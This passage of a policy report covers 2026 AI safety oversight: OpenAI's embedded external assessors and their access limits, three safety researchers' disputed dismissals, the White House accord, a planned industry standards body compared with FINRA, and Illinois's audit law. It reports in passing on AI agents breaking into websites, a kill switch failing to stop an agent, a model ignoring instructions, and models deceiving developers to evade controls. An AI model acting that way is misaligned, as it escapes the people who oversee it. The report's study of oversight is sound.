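| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers; will also publish findings |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Sets its own priorities within the access that OpenAI agrees to |
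| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception | Six weeks on site; only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |

OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed to another assessment of the monitoring system. That would be an obvious chance to check the fixes that nobody verified after the summer.

None of the four is assessing safety culture, so it would be unfair to fault them for saying little about it. But assessors who spend weeks in a company's offices will learn something about how people work there, and the terms determine how much of this they can publish.

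Mother Jones reports that OpenAI often approves each member of an assessor's team. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so it isn't a neutral observer, but OpenAI concedes in a footnote that METR's assessment is narrower than the one METR proposed in October. OpenAI's say over who is on the team, like any company's say over its auditors, is less worrying if it has to give reasons for rejecting someone.

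Goodfire's role is closest to that of a contractor, a comparison thezvi makes. thezvi also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence. Still, its main readers are the people whose models it examines. Its work may make those models safer, but it offers the public less assurance than a report written for outsiders.

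OpenAI's announcement also covers disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, and it provides for a delay before assessors publish. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had already asked in September for time to fix problems before publication. A delay makes sense for a security hole, which attackers could use before it is fixed, but much less sense for a finding that managers ignored a warning.

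### When an employee tells Apollo something

Apollo Research has published the most about its terms, and some of them are good. Apollo says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that it can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, a right it calls "meta-transparency" and regards as essential. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect those conclusions. METR and Redwood had no such right in the summer.

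The terms for talking to staff are much tighter. OpenAI selects the employees whom Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If an employee OpenAI has not selected approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

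According to Apollo's summary, which thezvi quotes, Apollo also can't publish information based on its approved conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer on the approved list tells Apollo that a manager cut a safety test short to meet a deadline. If Apollo finds records showing that a five-day test stopped after two days, it has established that part independently and can publish it, subject to redactions. The records probably won't show why the test stopped, so Apollo has to ask OpenAI to attest that the manager was trying to meet a deadline. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal but not the engineer's explanation.

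OpenAI's rule gives the company a veto over any finding that rests only on what staff have said. There is a fair argument for the rule, since employees can be mistaken, repeat gossip or hold a grudge, and a company doesn't want one person's remark to appear as an established fact. But the procedure that Brundage and colleagues propose for draft reports would deal with this and still let an auditor publish a finding that the company disputes.

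The veto may not matter much for technical claims, because logs and code can often confirm what an engineer says. But logs can't confirm a claim about culture such as "People on my team are afraid to delay a training run," and OpenAI would have to attest that its own staff are afraid. Even a well-meaning company might feel unable to do that, since it can't observe its employees' fears any more directly than Apollo can. The rule therefore blocks most of what interviews could add to a study of culture.

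It may also expose the staff who talk to Apollo. To get an attestation, Apollo presumably has to tell OpenAI what it wants to publish. OpenAI knows who is on the approved list, so if the list is short, managers could guess who made a particular remark.

Apollo's right to report refusals could still be valuable. If Apollo reported that it had asked for ten attestations and OpenAI had declined nine, readers would learn something about OpenAI's openness without seeing the withheld remarks.

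### Altman's pledge and OpenAI's explanation

On 12 September Altman said OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the assessors' access is very narrow, and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees at all. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. An employee who couldn't use Slack and needed permission to talk to most colleagues would find it hard to do the job.

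Apollo Research had made a similar case itself in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), published on 29 September. It argued that outside testing needs access equivalent to an employee's, partly because many risks depend as much on the procedures and norms around a model as on the model itself. Seven weeks later, Apollo accepted considerably less access and called the pilot an ambitious first step towards broader rights. Accepting may have been sensible, since OpenAI could have refused it any access. But EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Nightingale's researchers warned the limits could leave Apollo unable to reach a definite finding.

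OpenAI describes the same terms more favourably. Lama Ahmad, who leads its outside assurance work, said assessors get deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, the ones that matter most for checking safety claims. Gaby Raila, a spokesperson, told the broadcaster that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that OpenAI expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. OpenAI also has a process for giving assessors official statements about things they have learned informally, which appears to be the company's description of the attestation rule.

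A company new to embedded assessment can reasonably start small, and OpenAI chose credible assessors. While thezvi welcomes the programme, he insists that it doesn't meet Altman's commitment. He notes that OpenAI presented it as a way to meet its obligations under the White House accord, a voluntary agreement that six companies had signed in late September, and didn't mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge. A lack of standards doesn't fully explain the programme's narrow terms, because a month earlier Anthropic had given METR nearly the same access as its own staff.

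OpenAI calls these agreements a first phase. If the next ones cover internal messages and let staff approach assessors freely, Altman will appear to have kept his pledge late rather than broken it.

### Robinson's essay

David Robinson worked at OpenAI for three and a half years and helped draft its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. His last role was Safety Transparency Lead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*. After leaving, he argued in an October essay in The Atlantic that specific rules and new laws wouldn't be enough and that AI companies also needed to talk about culture.

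He criticized "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards as problems emerge. He thought this no longer suited systems as powerful as OpenAI's. People Matters quotes him as writing that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear plants or busy airports, with so many layers of protection that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. As evidence, he cited the Hugging Face break-in and a later incident in which a kill switch failed to stop an agent.

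OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. In one case, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*, it cancelled the release of its Astra 6.1 model after finding that it was unreliable and frequently ignored instructions.

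That decision is some evidence that OpenAI sometimes acts before a disaster. It doesn't refute Robinson, who was complaining about how the company usually works and could reply that it became more careful only after Hugging Face. A reviewer with access to records could test his claim by comparing the dates when OpenAI adopted its main safeguards with the dates of its incidents. If most of the safeguards came within weeks after an incident they would have prevented, Robinson is right that the company reacts to problems. If most were in place earlier, his essay describes the worst cases rather than the usual practice.

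Robinson knew OpenAI's safety policy from the inside, so his essay can help outsiders work out what to look for. It can't show how common the problem is, because he saw some teams more closely than others, and people who leave a company are often less happy with it than those who stay. Asking only current staff would bias the evidence the other way, since they have salaries and shares to protect. Robinson also said he should have stayed and fought for a change in thinking, but that the pace of work made this next to impossible. If other safety staff say the same, OpenAI has a problem that a better reporting channel won't fix, because people can raise concerns and still have no time to get anything changed.

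ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports a similar accusation from California's attorney general, whose lawsuit alleges that OpenAI's internal culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. This is only one side's claim so far, but a lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal messages, which none of the four assessors can demand.

### Three dismissals

On 1 October OpenAI said it had "parted ways" with three people for mishandling sensitive information. They were Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on that investigation. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough.

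OpenAI accused three safety researchers it had fired of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* by Mowshowitz (the blogger thezvi). OpenAI said the misconduct went further than that, and that it hadn't dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns.

A week later the three published a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies. In it, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, deny acting outside their jobs and describe three rather different cases:

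- Korbak writes that talking to METR was part of the investigation, for which OpenAI was still developing its policies as the work went on. He says OpenAI told him verbally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong.
- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. He says he checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. According to him, OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations.
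- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She says she asked the IT department to remove it, that the department failed to do so, and that she later opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes.

The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces Korbak's account of how a security guard took his badge and walked him out. Korbak believes he was really fired because he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

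OpenAI disputes this. It told Forlini (2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*) that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations, and it didn't link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. An unnamed research leader wrote "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns" in an internal memo that OpenAI gave to the press, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* quotes another statement, in which the company said it needs a high degree of trust to do its work.

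The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. In OpenAI's favour, all three had openly criticised AI development while they worked there. On 11 September Korbak posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so. Mowshowitz accepts that the company may also have legal reasons to keep the details of a dismissal private, but he finds scepticism reasonable given OpenAI's record.

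That record includes the case of Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024 for alleged leaking after he sent board members a memo about weak security. In Hindustan Times' *Ex-OpenAI employee on why he was fired*, he says the supposed leak was a safety-planning document that he had checked for sensitive information and then shared for feedback, which he says was normal practice at the company. OpenAI disagreed with many of his claims about its work. The later dismissals involve the same kind of dispute, in which the company says a rule was clear and the employee says everyone worked that way, though his case doesn't prove that those dismissals were unfair.

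A reviewer could investigate that without judging anyone's motives. The reviewer would need the written policy in force at the time, the messages in question, and examples of other employees who shared similar material. OpenAI's explanation would be hard to believe if it had tolerated the same conduct in people who raised no concerns, but the researchers' account would be much weaker if the policy was clear and OpenAI had applied it to others. The reviewer should also ask what the oversight bodies did after they received the letter.

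Outsiders can already check some of the three researchers' predictions. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR or to give outside auditors much narrower access. OpenAI still works with METR, but the November terms are narrow, and Korbak called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI was quietly withdrawing. The researchers also asked for clear rules on how staff may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI says it strongly agrees with their recommendations. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI would say this whether or not it meant it, and suggests judging the company by whether those rules turn out to be clear and good.

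### How fear changes what reviewers hear

A dismissal can frighten staff even when the company had good grounds for it, because colleagues don't see the evidence. If they can't tell which rule the person broke, they will probably avoid anything similar to what that person did. At OpenAI that could include talking to outside assessors, since two of the three dismissed employees say the company gave this as its reason.

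It is hard to say how afraid OpenAI's staff are. The researchers write that their former colleagues have become afraid to speak, but the researchers are parties to the dispute. They also mention that 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition for slower AI development, which shows that many people there felt safe enough to disagree in public before the dismissals. In his post on the dismissals, Mowshowitz noted that people at OpenAI hadn't commented on them. They may have been afraid, or may have thought it wrong to discuss former colleagues' cases without knowing the facts.

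Fear lowers the number of problems that staff report to reviewers. Suppose (the figures are invented) that assessors interview 40 employees, 12 of whom have seen a manager overrule a safety objection. If all 12 say so, the assessors hear about it from 30 per cent of interviewees. If only 4 of the 12 dare to mention it, the figure is 10 per cent, the same as at a company where only 4 of 40 interviewees had seen this and all of them spoke freely.

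If *s* is the share of staff who have seen a problem and *h* is the share of those people who will admit it, the share that the assessors hear from is

*s* × *h*

The interviews alone reveal only this product. If a round of dismissals cuts *h* from 90 to 30 per cent, reports of problems fall by two-thirds even though nothing has improved. A company could sincerely publish that fall as progress.

Reviewers can estimate *h* if they have documents recording a particular event. Suppose the minutes of a meeting show that a manager overruled an objection in front of 12 people. The reviewers ask those 12, among other questions, whether they have ever seen this happen, and 4 say yes. That suggests *h* is about one-third, and dividing the 10 per cent by one-third gives the true 30 per cent. With only 12 people the estimate is rough. If people admit more readily to things that are already in the minutes,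 the estimate of *h* will also be too high and the corrected percentage too low.

The method requires access that OpenAI's assessors mostly lack. They would need internal messages or minutes to find such an event, and permission to interview everyone who was there. An approved list helps nervous employees because OpenAI has authorised the conversation, but it gives them no protection for what they say. Employees who remember Korbak's account of losing his job over conversations with METR may want that protection in writing.

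OpenAI could fairly easily protect employees who speak to assessors. It could promise that nobody will lose their job for what they tell an assessor in good faith, and let someone outside the company review the dismissal of anyone who has spoken to one. Until it does, assessors may hear more from former employees, who no longer have a job at OpenAI to lose.

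## The White House accord and the labs' own standards body

OpenAI presented its assessor programme as a way to meet its obligations under an accord that executives of six companies signed with President Donald Trump on 29 September 2026. Under the accord, each company arranges its own checks. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a body that would write common standards for these checks. Their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices the US brokerage firms that pay for it. FINRA works under a government regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), but in late September the three AI companies were planning to set up their body without one.

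### What the six companies signed

The accord is one page long, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Microsoft has its own safety framework, but its chief executive attended the meeting without signing.

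The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the text, in which each company promises to:

- monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release, with particular attention to cyber, biological and chemical threats and to models that hack into other systems
- give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems
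- bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls "are operating as intended"
- have an independent committee of its board oversee all this, receive the auditors' reports and make sure that problems get fixed

The internal team may be a change for some signatories. Stelling and colleagues scored the companies' safety frameworks in 2025 and gave OpenAI and Meta zero on the involvement of internal auditors in managing AI risk.

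The board committee would help a later checker most. Its minutes should show when directors heard about a problem, and the next audit should show whether anyone fixed it. But the committee's independence depends on how secure its members' jobs are. At Meta, for example, Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so he can replace directors who displease him.

The outside auditor has to check whether a company's controls operate as intended, but not whether they are good enough. Homewood and colleagues would call this a compliance review. If a company designs a monitoring system to catch one attack in ten and it does, the system is operating as intended. The company also chooses the auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, so six companies could hire six auditors who measure different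 things.

None of the four promises concerns whether staff can raise concerns, and none obliges a company to publish what its auditor finds.

### If a company does nothing

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Hindustan Times notes that it isn't legally enforceable. He also said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but didn't name members or explain how it would work. In the two-firm game, a company that drops such a pledge loses trust only if someone finds out, and it faces no other penalty.

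A company that told customers or investors that an independent auditor had approved its controls, when none had, could still face claims for deception under ordinary law. This protects the public against false statements, but it also gives a cautious company a reason to make no statements at all.

Two of the six have since announced work with outside evaluators. Anthropic gave METR nearly as much access as an employee has in October, and OpenAI named its four assessors in November. The accord was not the only cause, because Altman had promised evaluators access more than two weeks before OpenAI signed.

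It is harder to tell what Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia have done. Google is helping to plan the standards body. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces a post in which Zuckerberg praised the accord and said the audits should give people more confidence in each lab's technology. Neither of these is an audit, but silence doesn't prove inaction, because the four promises have no dates and no company promised to name its auditor. A journalist or a large customer could ask each company who its auditor is, who sits on the board committee, and when the committee last received an audit report.

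### From a federal watchdog to a private one

The standards body began as a stronger proposal from Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind. On 14 July he called for a US-led body to test the most powerful models. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* says companies would submit models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first, but once the process had been shown to work, no company could release a frontier model in the United States without going through it.

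Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which the Treasury Secretary had helped to develop. The plan then stalled. Stan (2026) writes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. The White House had also told the three companies to reach an industry consensus before the government got involved, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*.

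OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on the idea of a standards body. Further details come from anonymous sources. On 24 September The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

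Asianet Newsable gives the fullest account of the standards body's intended work. The body would set qualifications for independent auditors of AI models and companies, write guidelines for reporting safety and security incidents, support outside organisations that test models before release, and define what the companies' voluntary commitments mean in practice. Those definitions could be valuable where the commitments are vague.

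The planners disagree about whether the body should also test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, already does some testing, but some planners think it lacks the resources to test frontier models thoroughly.

Their shortlists include people from both political parties. For chief executive they considered Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser to Trump, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed science policy under President Biden. Condoleezza Rice, the former Secretary of State, was a possible chair.

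The possible scientific advisers are a more awkward choice. One is Beth Barnes, who founded and runs METR. If she helped decide who qualifies as an auditor, she would be judging her own organisation and its rivals. Another is Paul Christiano, who advises the government's testing centre and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. Few people know the subject as well as they do, so the body may have to accept such conflicts of interest. It could still keep advisers out of decisions about their own organisations and publish a record of when they stepped aside.

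### How it compares with FINRA

| | FINRA | The planned AI body |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory by law for nearly all US brokerage firms | Voluntary |
| Standards | FINRA writes rules; the SEC has to approve most of them | The body would write them; no government approval planned |
| Money | Fees from member firms | Hassabis expected most of it to come from industry |
| Board | Public governors outnumber industry ones | Shortlist for the chair; voting rules not announced |
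| Inspection | FINRA's own examiners, who can demand records and testimony | Outside auditors whom the body considers qualified; possibly its own tests |
| Discipline | Fines, suspension, expulsion; appeal to the SEC and then the courts | Not set out |
| Regulator above it | The SEC | None planned in September |

The SEC can reject a FINRA rule that suits FINRA's members but not the public, overturn a punishment that FINRA imposes unfairly, and inspect and discipline FINRA itself. Without such a regulator, nobody outside the AI standards body could block a weak standard, and a company that felt mistreated could only appeal to the body itself or go to court.

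FINRA's punishments have force because membership is compulsory. A brokerage that FINRA expels generally has to stop doing business with the public, but an AI developer could leave the planned body and release a model the next day. Customers or insurers could choose to make leaving more expensive, as the nuclear industry's insurer does for plant owners who might leave INPO.

FINRA's most useful power for checking safety culture is its right to demand records and testimony. Its examiners can require a broker to answer questions, and a broker who refuses can lose the right to work in the industry. An AI examiner with the same power could read the register of staff concerns and question the manager who closed them. OpenAI's assessors have no comparable power. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, companies currently grant outsiders access at their own discretion, release by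 release.

An industry's own standards body can fail even with a government regulator above it. Bernard Madoff's brokerage belonged to FINRA, and the SEC had received repeated warnings about him, but neither exposed his fraud before it collapsed in December 2008. Peer reviewers and the government regulator also missed the corrosion at Davis-Besse.

AI is also harder to examine than a brokerage. An examiner can check whether a client's money is where the broker says it is, but there is no equally settled way to measure whether a model is dangerous. An AI standards body with early access to every leading company's models would hold something unlike anything FINRA's examiners have had to protect. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, that access would make it one of the world's most valuable targets for spies.

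### Standards that members already meet

Companies that write their own standards are tempted to write down what they already do, or to leave out the amounts, as the chemical industry did in its pollution code. An AI evaluator funded by the industry faces a similar temptation, and the Council on Foreign Relations article compares it to the credit-rating agencies, which lost public trust in the 2008 crisis.

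But AI companies' practices differ. When Stelling and colleagues combined the best promises of twelve companies, the result scored just over half of the possible marks, about three times the median company's score. Most members would have a lot to do even if the new body only required them to match the best existing practice, but a standard limited to what Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all do already would require no change from those three. The voting rules will matter because, if each founder can block a standard, the founder with the weakest practice will in effect set it.

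Outsiders will be able to check whether the first standards require anything new by comparing them with what the three companies published beforehand. For example, a rule that an outside body must certify each company's system for reporting concerns would require all three to change, since the Future of Life Institute gave each of them zero for this in July 2026. None of them would have to change anything to meet a rule that companies must have a whistleblowing policy.

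The Council on Foreign Relations article suggests that AI companies pay for shared testing tools that every evaluator could use, but not for the work of defining what "safe" and "tested" mean. This would partly meet Hassabis's point that the body needs substantial industry money to hire top technical staff and run large-scale tests. Employing people to write the standards costs less than the computers, so a government or a charity could plausibly pay for it. The board would still need watching. FINRA's public governors outnumber its industry governors, but the article warns that public members can acquire conflicts of interest of their own.

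### Cohere's cartel charge

On 13 September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. In a blog post quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), he accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who would write the rules, who could take part and whose interests the rules would protect.

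Gomez has an interest in the outcome. Cohere came last of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues scored, so almost any serious standard would give it a lot of work. He may still be right that rules can favour large companies. Suppose, for illustration, that testing and audits cost every company $5 million a year. A developer with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.01 per cent of it on them, while one with $100 million would spend 5 per cent. A 30-day wait before release would also hurt a company with one product more than a company with ten.

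FINRA deals with this by charging larger firms more and reserving seats on its board for small ones. The AI body could do the same, and could apply its strictest requirements only to models that pass a danger threshold. It shouldn't exempt small companies altogether, because a model that helps someone build a biological weapon is just as dangerous if a small company made it.

Participation is easier to fix than cost, and the founders could start now. Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord and promised to meet the others regularly to set standards, but they aren't among the three companies reported to be planning the body. Adding only Meta, xAI and Nvidia would still leave its membership entirely American. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, US allies are likely to be reluctant to accept a body funded by American companies as a judge of international standards. If Cohere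 and a few other foreign developers had votes and the founders couldn't outvote everyone else, the cartel charge would be much weaker.

### What rivals may lawfully agree

The word "cartel" also raises a question of competition law. The Sherman Act, the main US competition law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If rivals agree to fix prices, limit output or divide up customers, courts condemn the agreement without much further inquiry. They are more lenient towards product standards and usually weigh the benefits against the harm to competition.

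On that basis, AI companies can probably agree on how to test whether a model can help someone make biological weapons, or on a common form for reporting incidents. An agreement that nobody will release a new model for six months is much riskier, because it looks like a limit on output. A rule that each model must pass a safety test before release falls in between. It is uncertain how a court would treat any of these agreements, and companies would need legal advice before making them.

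Good intentions do not exempt an agreement among competitors from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defence.

The Court has also ruled on a case close to what Gomez fears. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel conduit, the piping that protects electrical wires, recruited people to join a fire-safety association and vote against approving plastic conduit, and they narrowly won the vote. The Court upheld the verdict against them, even though the association's rules allowed them to bring in new members. So a small developer that lost business because its rivals rigged a safety standard would have some chance in court, but it could run out of money before the case ended.

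Brokers have more room to cooperate because the SEC supervises them. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court allowed the exchange's members to fix their commissions because Congress had given the SEC the job of reviewing those rates. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Court ruled against the exchange for cutting off a non-member's telephone connections without a hearing, an action the SEC had no power to review.

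A private AI body would have no such protection. Trump's signature on the accord probably doesn't provide it, because the Court held in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940) that informal approval by officials is no defence to price-fixing. Without a government regulator, the companies could write weak standards, but they would take a legal risk if they agreed on the strongest measures, such as a joint pause. Congress could remove that risk by passing an exemption, ideally one that covered only agreements a regulator had approved.

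### Whether it would take the place of law

Critics also fear that politicians will treat the accord and the standards body as a reason not to legislate. The administration gave critics grounds for this fear when the vice president praised its preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

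The companies can reply that they asked for federal oversight and didn't get it, so their body would fill a gap the government left. The accord's signatories also accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but they set no date for doing so and named no event that would trigger it. Hassabis's July proposal was better in this respect, because it would make testing compulsory once the tests had been shown to work.

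In both older industries, the government regulator came first. Congress created the SEC in 1934 and provided for associations like FINRA four years later. The NRC was already licensing reactors when utilities founded INPO. The industry bodies added to a legal minimum that already bound their members. The planned AI body would come before any federal regulator of that kind, which makes it easier for an administration that dislikes regulation to call the problem solved.

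The accord hasn't stopped other governments from pursuing binding rules. On 10 November Australia announced that it would legislate mandatory safety and security protections that frontier AI companies operating there must follow, with a new regulator and "significant penalties". Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists the proposed duties, which include allowing independent evaluation and rapidly telling the government about incidents. On the same day, the government released recommendations from a review of how OpenAI's agents had got into one of its health websites, and called the disclosure of that incident inadequate. Voluntary reporting guidelines would be a weak answer to this complaint, because a company could ignore them.

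A standards body could still help with such a law. Piper Alderman notes that Australia has published no draft legislation and hasn't settled which companies and models it will cover. Someone will have to define an incident and decide how many hours companies have to report one "rapidly". The companies' engineers know a lot about both questions, and legislators could adopt their definitions. Legislators should first check whether those definitions would have required OpenAI to report the break-in at the health website, and how soon.

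## Laws that require reports and audits

Illinois has already passed the kind of law Australia is planning. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, and it requires the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the comparable laws in California and New York don't require an audit. The European Union has a regulator that can demand information from developers and a code of practice that mentions risk culture by name. The Illinois law and the EU's AI Act apply to a company whether or not it agrees to them, unlike the White House accord.

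### The companies Illinois covers

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) passed the state House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. It applies to companies that train a "frontier model", meaning one that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, including any later fine-tuning. The strictest duties apply to "large" developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* names Anthropic and OpenAI as two of them.

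Smaller developers of frontier models, such as one with $100 million in revenue, don't need an audit. Sparing them that expense partly answers Cohere's worry about rules that favour large companies. They still have to publish a short report with each new model and tell the state about any critical safety incident within 72 hours.

But the definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. In most cases, someone must have died or been injured. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage). Under this definition, OpenAI probably wouldn't have had to report its agents' break-in at the Australian health website unless the agents had also deceived OpenAI in that way.

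### What the auditor has to examine

From 2028 a large developer must publish a safety framework on ten topics and follow it. The topics include how the company tests for dangerous abilities, how it uses the results in deciding whether to release a model or use it widely in-house, and what internal governance ensures this happens. Once a year the auditor checks whether the company has "substantially complied". Homewood and colleagues call this kind of check a compliance review. The act sets no minimum level of safety.

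A company that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. Under this rule, Anthropic could still have withdrawn its ASL-4 promise, but it would probably have had to publish its reasons prominently on its website.

The audit report must also include a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls, including whether senior people are responsible for carrying out the framework and have enough power to do it. This is the part of the audit closest to safety culture. A good auditor would look for a release that one of these people delayed and ask what happened to that person afterwards, rather than just copy the job description.

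The auditor has a right to all "materials" reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes, but the act doesn't mention interviews. Most auditors will probably ask to interview staff, as they normally do, but a company could refuse by arguing that it only has to hand over documents. An audit of documents alone would be no better than an AAL-1 audit. The company can also make the auditor read the documents on its premises and restrict note-taking.

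### Who may audit, and what the public gets

The company chooses and pays the auditor, so Illinois keeps the auditee-pays model that failed in Gujarat. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the company can't make the fee depend on the result. These rules are sensible, but they don't remove an auditor's fear of losing the next contract. Unlike Gujarat, Illinois doesn't limit how many years in a row a company can use the same audit firm.

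The act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether free use of a company's models would count. Nor does it expressly stop an organisation from auditing a framework that it helped to write, as SaferAI helped to write G42's. The act does require the audit report to describe how the auditor manages conflicts of interest and to list any that the auditor's staff have.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a copy with "appropriate redactions". It may redact to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. A finding that engineers are afraid of their manager, for example, would be hard to justify redacting as a trade secret. Under the weaker terms of METR's November study, Anthropic could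 redact any non-public information.

State officials, too, are entitled only to the redacted report. But legislators evidently expected the state to obtain full copies sometimes, because they exempted such copies from freedom-of-information requests.

The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. These penalties cover missing audits, false statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, and failures to follow the framework. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-2 audit costs $1 million or more, so a company that skipped its first audit could save about as much as the maximum fine for a first violation. However, the missing report would be easy to notice and would bring bad publicity. A false statement about what happens inside the company is much harder to detect, so the same fine deters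 it less.

### Speaking up in Illinois

The Illinois rules on raising concerns are better than most companies' own rules. From January 2027, a large developer must let employees who manage the risk of critical incidents report dangers anonymously, and must give those who report monthly updates. Every quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except anyone a report accuses. Anthropic scored zero in the AI Safety Index for giving feedback within three months, and the rules will require it to give feedback monthly.

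These duties should create roughly the dated register that a reviewer needs. But the annual audit covers only the act's section on frameworks and published reports, and the reporting channel is in a different section. If a company includes the channel in its framework, the auditor should check it, because the company has to follow its framework. That gives a cautious company a reason to leave the channel out.

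The act also protects these employees when they take certain concerns to the state, a federal authority, their own superiors or a colleague with authority to investigate. The auditor isn't on that list, so an employee who tells the auditor that managers buried a concern may have no protection under this section. The section also wouldn't have covered Korbak's conversations with METR or Balesni's with other companies. The penalties above don't apply to retaliation, so an employee who loses a job would have to rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act, which the same bill extended to cover reports of violations. Legislators could close much of this gap by adding the auditor to the list and requiring the audit to cover the reporting channel.

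The act currently regulates companies' conduct by requiring them to have a reporting channel and respond to the people who use it, but the audit mostly covers documents.

### The EU's measure on risk culture

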